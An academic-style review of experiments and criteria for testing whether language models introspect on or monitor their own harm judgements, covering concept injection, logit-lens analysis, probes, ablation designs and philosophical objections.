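Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an injected concept without its answer showing it. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When it answered, the model could still use the stored results of its earlier computation, but the injection had stopped and its earlier words contained no clue.

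They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. When they simply asked, it was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's results, it was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. "No" was still the more likely answer.

They used the logit lens to see where the signal went. It applies the model's language-model head to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the word the model would favour if it stopped computing there. After an injection, "yes" emerged around layer 48 of 64, and its probability came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

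The activations also contained information about which concept it was. When the model was given a list of nine concepts, its top answer at layer 62 was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. With the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. A detector that responded only to noise or to the size of the activations could not produce these results.

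Other results fit less well with the idea that the model is inspecting itself. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the answers to those questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

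Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they don't claim to have found second-order metacognitive monitoring. The signal they found inside Qwen resembles a harm signal in that researchers can read it but it mostly doesn't affect the model's behaviour. It is better evidence than a probe in one respect, because the logit lens finds it using the model's own output weights rather than a classifier trained by an experimenter. With a different prompt, much of the signal reaches the output, so the model can use the information under some conditions.

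Training can greatly improve this ability. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained a model that detected steering with 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and named 71% of concepts it had not seen in training. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this as support for their finding, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that models can introspect more than they show by default. Singh and colleagues are more sceptical of trained models, because training may create a special-purpose detector instead of revealing an existing ability. They want evidence of a second-order process that researchers can identify inside the model and separate from its ordinary processing, and they describe the work by Macar and colleagues as a first step towards it.

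The most recent review is Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and found that explanations other than introspection could account for a good deal of the results. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and thinks these explanations generally undermine the case for introspection but don't settle it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller argues that it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

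This seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof. Lindsey's controls are good, but they don't include a prompt that makes Claude's state unusual without an injection, and open models have trouble with that condition.

### From injected concepts to harm signals

None of these experiments involves asking a model about its harm signal while it handles a harmful request. In their own summary, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that if models can detect injected concepts, they should also be able to access naturally occurring activations.

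A model's ability to notice an injected concept, such as bread, is weak evidence that it could notice its own mistaken judgement about harm. An injected concept stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. A high harm signal during a request for bomb instructions is expected given the text, so a detector of unusual states would not flag it. Such a detector might also miss a jailbreak that the model confidently misjudges as an innocent question, because the model's state could then look ordinary.

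A model may monitor its harm signals even if it can't report them. Rats can't describe their confidence, but they act on it. Qwen's output denied an injection that its late layers had registered. Training can also interfere with reports. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Reports about harm might be especially prone to this interference, because safety training gives models stock responses to the subject.

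An accurate report would be hard to interpret for a different reason: the model could produce it without examining its harm signal. When asked whether the signal is high, the model can judge whether the request is harmful and answer accordingly. If the signal works properly, this method gives the right answer nearly every time. The philosopher Alex Byrne has proposed that people learn about their own beliefs in much the same way, answering "do I believe it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining.

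Steering doesn't remove the difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction to a request about making a cake, the model answered that the request could cause harm. If they had asked the model about its harm signal, it might well have said "high", but only because it had misjudged the request as harmful.

The model would reveal more by saying that the request looked harmless but that something in its processing was marking it as dangerous. Models can sometimes distinguish what they are reading from their internal state when the concept involved is neutral. Lindsey injected a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence, then asked in separate trials what word it was thinking about and what the sentence said. At moderate injection strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 could often name the word and also copy out the sentence exactly. A harm signal is a harder case because it changes how the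 model judges the request it is reading, whereas injecting a word like "bread" does not change what the sentence says.

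## What results would show the claim to be false?

Suppose a researcher believes that a model monitors its own harm judgements, and she trains a probe to detect its mistakes. If the probe does no better than chance, she can say that it read the wrong layer, that the signal isn't linear, or that she had too few examples. If the probe works, a sceptic can say that it detected something about the requests, such as how hard they are to classify. Both kinds of explanation are sometimes true. As people usually state the claim, then, neither result counts as evidence for or against it.

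### An experiment with its criteria fixed in advance

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, ran into both problems while studying whether a language model's activations contain the path it turned down when choosing between two. Google's Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze and answered A or B. A probe then had to use the activation just before the answer to identify which of six candidate states lay two steps along the path the model hadn't chosen. The mazes came in pairs that differed on the unchosen path, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe got both mazes right. Guessing would succeed on about 3% of pairs.

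Before opening the test data, Sion froze the probe, set a minimum sample size and named four baselines that the probe had to beat. One baseline used only seven features of the text and the model's choice, with no activations. It was right on 19.5% of 293 pairs and the probe on 2.0%, so the hypothesis failed. The probe did beat another baseline, which used averaged word embeddings and got nothing right. Without criteria fixed in advance, Sion could easily have reported only that comparison.

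Sion didn't conclude from the probe's failure that the information was absent. The probe couldn't identify even labels that appeared in the prompt, so its failure may have reflected its own limits. On development data, a better probe that used the model's activations for each candidate label got about 69% of pairs right. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each path, and a control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other one got 82%. The better probe's success therefore didn't show that it had read anything about the unchosen path.

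In the final version, the model's choice and the activations for the candidates stayed the same within a pair while the right answer switched, so the probe could not find the answer by elimination. The probe also had to pass positive controls, which are similar tasks that a working probe should succeed on. It identified a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and how that path continued 75.6% of the time. For the unchosen path it scored 52.1%, against 50% for guessing. Sion calls this result exploratory, but it is much more informative than the first failure because the same probe had just succeeded on similar tasks.

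Sion also nearly set the chance level too low. The plan was to count pairs again, assuming that a guessing probe would get both answers right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two members of a pair gets both right half the time by chance. In simulations, such a probe passed the planned test every time, so Sion replaced the test before collecting the data. Anyone who pairs harmful requests with harmless rewrites, as Han and colleagues did for SafeSwitch, could make the same mistake.

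### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case that a state is about the model's own processing, though none would prove it.

The signal should generalise as broadly as its proposed content implies. If it represents that the model has probably misjudged a request, it should rise both when the model takes a jailbreak for a harmless story and when it takes a question about killing a mosquito for a threat. If it rises only for role-play jailbreaks, it is only detecting role-play. A signal claimed to represent one property of one layer can respond more narrowly.

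Existing probes for wrong answers don't generalise well. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes to predict whether Gemma-3-4B would get a question wrong before it answered. On new collections of questions, AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 for medicine and from 0.759 to 0.709 for reading comprehension. When probes trained on one kind of task were tested on the other, they averaged 0.500 and 0.489, which is about chance. Some of the loss came from how the probes were built, since training on several collections and keeping only 250 of the activation's 2,560 entries raised AUROC on unseen collections to 0.689 and 0.807.

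Singh and colleagues also want the model to use the state later as information about its own processing, for example to hedge. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tried to show this with conflicting answers in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave Llama-3.3-70B a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France, and told it to trust either the user or its own knowledge if the two conflicted. Then they strengthened both answers in its activations, which raised the conflict without changing the text. When the model had originally given the true answer, this switched its answer in 10.3% of cases if the instruction favoured the user and 1.4% if it favoured the model's own knowledge. They suggest that the model tracks conflict and follows the instruction more closely when conflict is high.

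A simpler explanation is that an instruction to trust the user may already bring the model closer to the user's answer, so the same push makes it switch to that answer more often. The paper's measurements fit this explanation. Across all the questions, the median lead of the true answer in Llama's activations was 0.12 under the instruction to trust the user and 0.26 under the other instruction.

Finally, researchers should be able to separate what the state supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. For harm judgements the obvious cue is difficulty, so the test needs hard requests the model judges correctly and easy ones it misjudges.

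### What the two accounts predict

The table states the four criteria as predictions that an experiment could contradict. The signal is about the request on the first-order account, and about whether the model has judged the request correctly on the metacognitive account.

| Criterion | First-order account | Metacognitive account | Result that would refute the metacognitive account |
|---|---|---|---|
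| Concerns the model's own processing | The signal predicts another model's mistakes as well as this one's | The signal predicts this model's mistakes better than another's | No advantage on requests that only one of the two models gets wrong |
| Comes apart from first-order performance | Removing the signal makes harm verdicts worse | Removing it makes the model's confidence less informative but leaves its verdicts alone | Confidence suffers only as much as the verdicts do, or not at all |
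| Used in control | Strengthening the signal produces more refusals | Strengthening it produces more checking, hedging or delegating after either verdict | Only the refusal rate changes |
| Calibrated | Scores can match how often requests are harmful | Scores can match how often verdicts are wrong | Verdicts with high scores are wrong no more often than verdicts with low ones |

The last row sets a weak requirement, because a badly scaled signal can still be a monitoring signal. In every row, a negative result counts only if the instrument has passed positive controls, and it refutes the claim only for the signal and model tested. To make the claim falsifiable, researchers therefore have to name the model, layer and direction beforehand, because otherwise they can respond to any negative result by trying another layer.

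### Two models that make different mistakes

Suppose models A and B judge the same 2,000 requests, half of them harmful. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A alone is wrong on 0.2 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 320 requests, and B alone is wrong on another 320. The two verdicts differ on exactly these 640 requests. A researcher trains a probe on A's activations from other requests to predict A's errors, then checks whether its scores are higher on A's 320 errors than on B's.

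A signal that tracks only difficulty will fail. For example, if half the requests are easy and half are hard, and each model is wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, both models are still right 80% of the time overall.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is wrong | 90 | 210 |
| Only B is wrong | 90 | 210 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Both are right | 810 | 490 |

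Exactly one model now errs on 600 requests instead of 640, because difficulty makes some of their errors coincide. Over all 2,000 requests, a signal that is high for hard requests and low for easy ones detects A's errors with an AUROC of 0.66, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge. On the 600 requests, its AUROC is 0.5, because 210 of A's 300 errors are on hard requests, as are 210 of B's 300. Restricting the test to these requests removes the effect of difficulty only if the same requests are hard for both models, which is a reason to repeat the test with several versions of B.

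A score above 0.5 isn't enough, because A's answer margin, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "harmful" and "harmless", would also beat 0.5. A's errors tend to have small margins. With independent errors, the margin of an ideal observer with A's accuracy would score about 0.76. But the margin only measures how strongly A's evidence favoured its verdict, which is first-order confidence, and anyone with access to A's output probabilities can read it. A signal that scores 0.70 carries some information about A but does worse than the margin. The signal has to improve predictions when added to the margin, above all for errors that A made with a wide margin.

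*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for factual and multiple-choice tasks. Adding activations to a baseline built from the models' outputs raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. All four gains were statistically reliable, and the smallest came where the baseline was already close to perfect.

Nobody seems to have run the two-model test on harm judgements, but researchers have run similar tests. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

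In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's can hide self-knowledge. The models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so information about whether one model would be right was also good information about the other. They trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations then beat the best probe on another model's by 0.015 to 0.034 in average AUROC for the three smaller models. On mathematics questions, it had no advantage.

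The method somewhat exaggerates the advantage of a model's own activations over a peer's. A peer's activations partly reveal whether the peer will be right, which helps the probe on most questions but misleads it on those where the models differ. Still, the advantage would be hard to explain unless activations held some information specific to the model. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether a model retrieves a particular fact. Judging harm sometimes depends on retrieving a fact, as when a request names an obscure poison, and sometimes only on reading carefully, so the same test applied to harm could find an advantage or none.

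Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues made a similar comparison using scores for how strongly a model's activations encode each of two competing answers. In 356 cases where Llama's and Gemma's scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. But in all of these cases Gemma's scores were extreme and Llama's were close to zero. If Gemma tends to give extreme labels and Llama middling ones, each will predict its own scores better even without self-knowledge. A fair test also needs cases where Llama's scores are extreme and Gemma's are close to zero, just as the illustration has equal numbers of errors by A and B.

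### Removing the signal

A second hypothetical experiment tests whether the model relies on the signal to judge its own verdicts. Model A gives a confidence rating with each verdict, or decides whether to pass the request to a reviewer, as in the Delegate Game. The researcher then removes the candidate direction from A's activations and repeats the test.

| | Correct verdicts | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
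| Before removal | 80% | 0.76 |
| After, if the signal was A's only information about its errors | 80% | 0.50 |
| After, if the signal was evidence about the request | 70% | 0.67 |
| After, if A doesn't use the signal | 80% | 0.76 |

If the metacognitive account is right, type-2 sensitivity should fall while type-1 sensitivity stays the same. A smaller fall, such as to 0.65 with 80% of verdicts still correct, would also support it. The third row could be mistaken for this result because type-2 AUROC drops there too, but only because A has become worse at the task. A's confidence still reflects all the evidence it has left. Researchers can tell the two cases apart with meta-d′, which takes the quality of the verdicts into account.

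The confidence has to come from A's own behaviour. If the researcher reads it with a probe along the direction she has just removed, every request gets the same score, so the AUROC must be 0.5. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) shows the predicted pattern in a small artificial agent with a separate "self-model" module. Removing the module left accuracy at about 88%, while type-2 AUROC fell to chance and the agent's confidence became constant. This isn't surprising, because the module apparently supplied the agent's confidence, but the same pattern would be surprising in a language model that nobody had built that way.

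If removing the signal changes nothing, a defender of the claim can still argue that the removal was incomplete, since later layers may hold a second copy. The researcher should therefore check that a newly trained probe can't recover the signal, and that the same procedure changes behaviour when applied to a direction the model is known to use, such as one for refusal. She should also remove random directions, because any damage may lower the model's confidence.

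### Negative controls

Another useful control is to run every test on a system that nobody believes is self-aware, such as a simple harm classifier that counts words. If the classifier passes a criterion, that criterion is too weak to establish metacognition.

A word counter would pass several of the tests that people cite as evidence. It can label many requests correctly while a chatbot complies with them. An engineer can calibrate it with labelled examples and connect it to a refusal head, so that its score controls the combined system's behaviour. It would even pass the two-model test if that test didn't require beating the margin. If two word counters make different mistakes, each one's errors tend to lie close to its own boundary, so its score predicts its own errors better than the other's. But a word counter would fail the removal test, because its only score provides both the verdict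 and the confidence, and neither can be removed separately.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova offers another control, which tests definitions of introspection that require only self-monitoring to guide behaviour. Thermostats around a house measure the temperature in each room, share their readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors and controls itself and reports its states, but nobody thinks it introspects.

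A heating system also uses its signal, so use isn't sufficient for metacognition, but it may still be necessary. People use their confidence to decide what to check, and a signal that had no effect would be a poor candidate for monitoring.

### What would refute the sceptic?

Sceptics who think that harm signals concern only the request should also say in advance what would change their minds. They should give up that view if a signal in A's activations predicted both kinds of mistaken verdict (harmful requests judged harmless and harmless requests judged harmful), improved on predictions made from the margin alone, and kept working on new kinds of request. If removing the signal then made A worse at choosing what to delegate but no worse at judging harm, it would be hard to deny that A uses information about its own reliability.

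Part of this evidence already exists for factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by steering its confidence, and they argue that the strength of evidence in the output doesn't fully explain when models abstain. These results count against the claim that language models never act on their own confidence, but not against a narrower claim about harm judgements alone.

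An even stronger result would be a signal that a verdict is more likely wrong than right. In Fleming and Daw's simple first-order model, an observer can't reach that conclusion from the evidence that produced the verdict. A sceptic could answer that later layers had gathered more evidence about the request, as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the signal depends on the language model's verdict as well as on the request.

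Another test could be to ask the model for something that a simple readout can't provide. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report an internal feature, and acknowledges that one could call the result simply a "probe". It suggests harder tasks, such as having a model compare the importance of two of its internal features. For safety, researchers could ask the model whether its harm signal or its refusal signal is stronger, using requests whose text doesn't reveal the answer.

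### Can any test settle what a state represents?

Even if a signal passed all these tests, someone could object that it only behaves as though it were about the model's judgement. Singh and colleagues largely accept this objection. They offer no direct test for metarepresentation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

Supporters make similar concessions. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a competing answer into a model's activations, its reports about how strongly it held each answer shifted accordingly. They accept that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain this without any second-order process. Researchers also disagree about anomaly detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) doesn't count it against a model, because it may be the first stage of a metacognitive process, whereas Singh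 and colleagues treat it as the rival explanation.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the objection further. It argues that introspection in the full sense involves having a standing within a shared practice, which includes being entitled to one's claims, and that no fact about an isolated system settles whether it has that standing. On this view, no behavioural experiment, however good, could establish that a system introspects in the full sense.

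Zakharova argues for stricter conditions on introspection. One is a persistent subject, which a chatbot lacks because the steps of a conversation are connected only by stored text that the software feeds back in. Another is that the subject can't be mistaken about whose state it is noticing. A person can be wrong about being hungry, but can't notice hunger in the usual way and then wonder whose it is. A model that infers its temperature setting from the style of its own writing could make the same inference from another model's writing, so the question of whose setting it is does arise.

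These conditions are stricter than those for monitoring. In Proust's account, an animal can monitor its memory without any concept of itself, so a model could lack a persistent subject and still have a signal that warns of its mistakes. The two-model test addresses part of Zakharova's second worry because it checks whether A's activations contain information about A's errors and not B's, but it can't show that A takes the information to be about itself.

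If no result could count against the claim that a signal is metacognitive, no probe accuracy can count in its favour either. Singh and colleagues propose a workable interim rule: if an ordinary circuit explains a self-report, there is no reason to credit the model with introspection as well. They are fairly optimistic about applying it because researchers can inspect every computation in a language model, which they can't do with a monkey.
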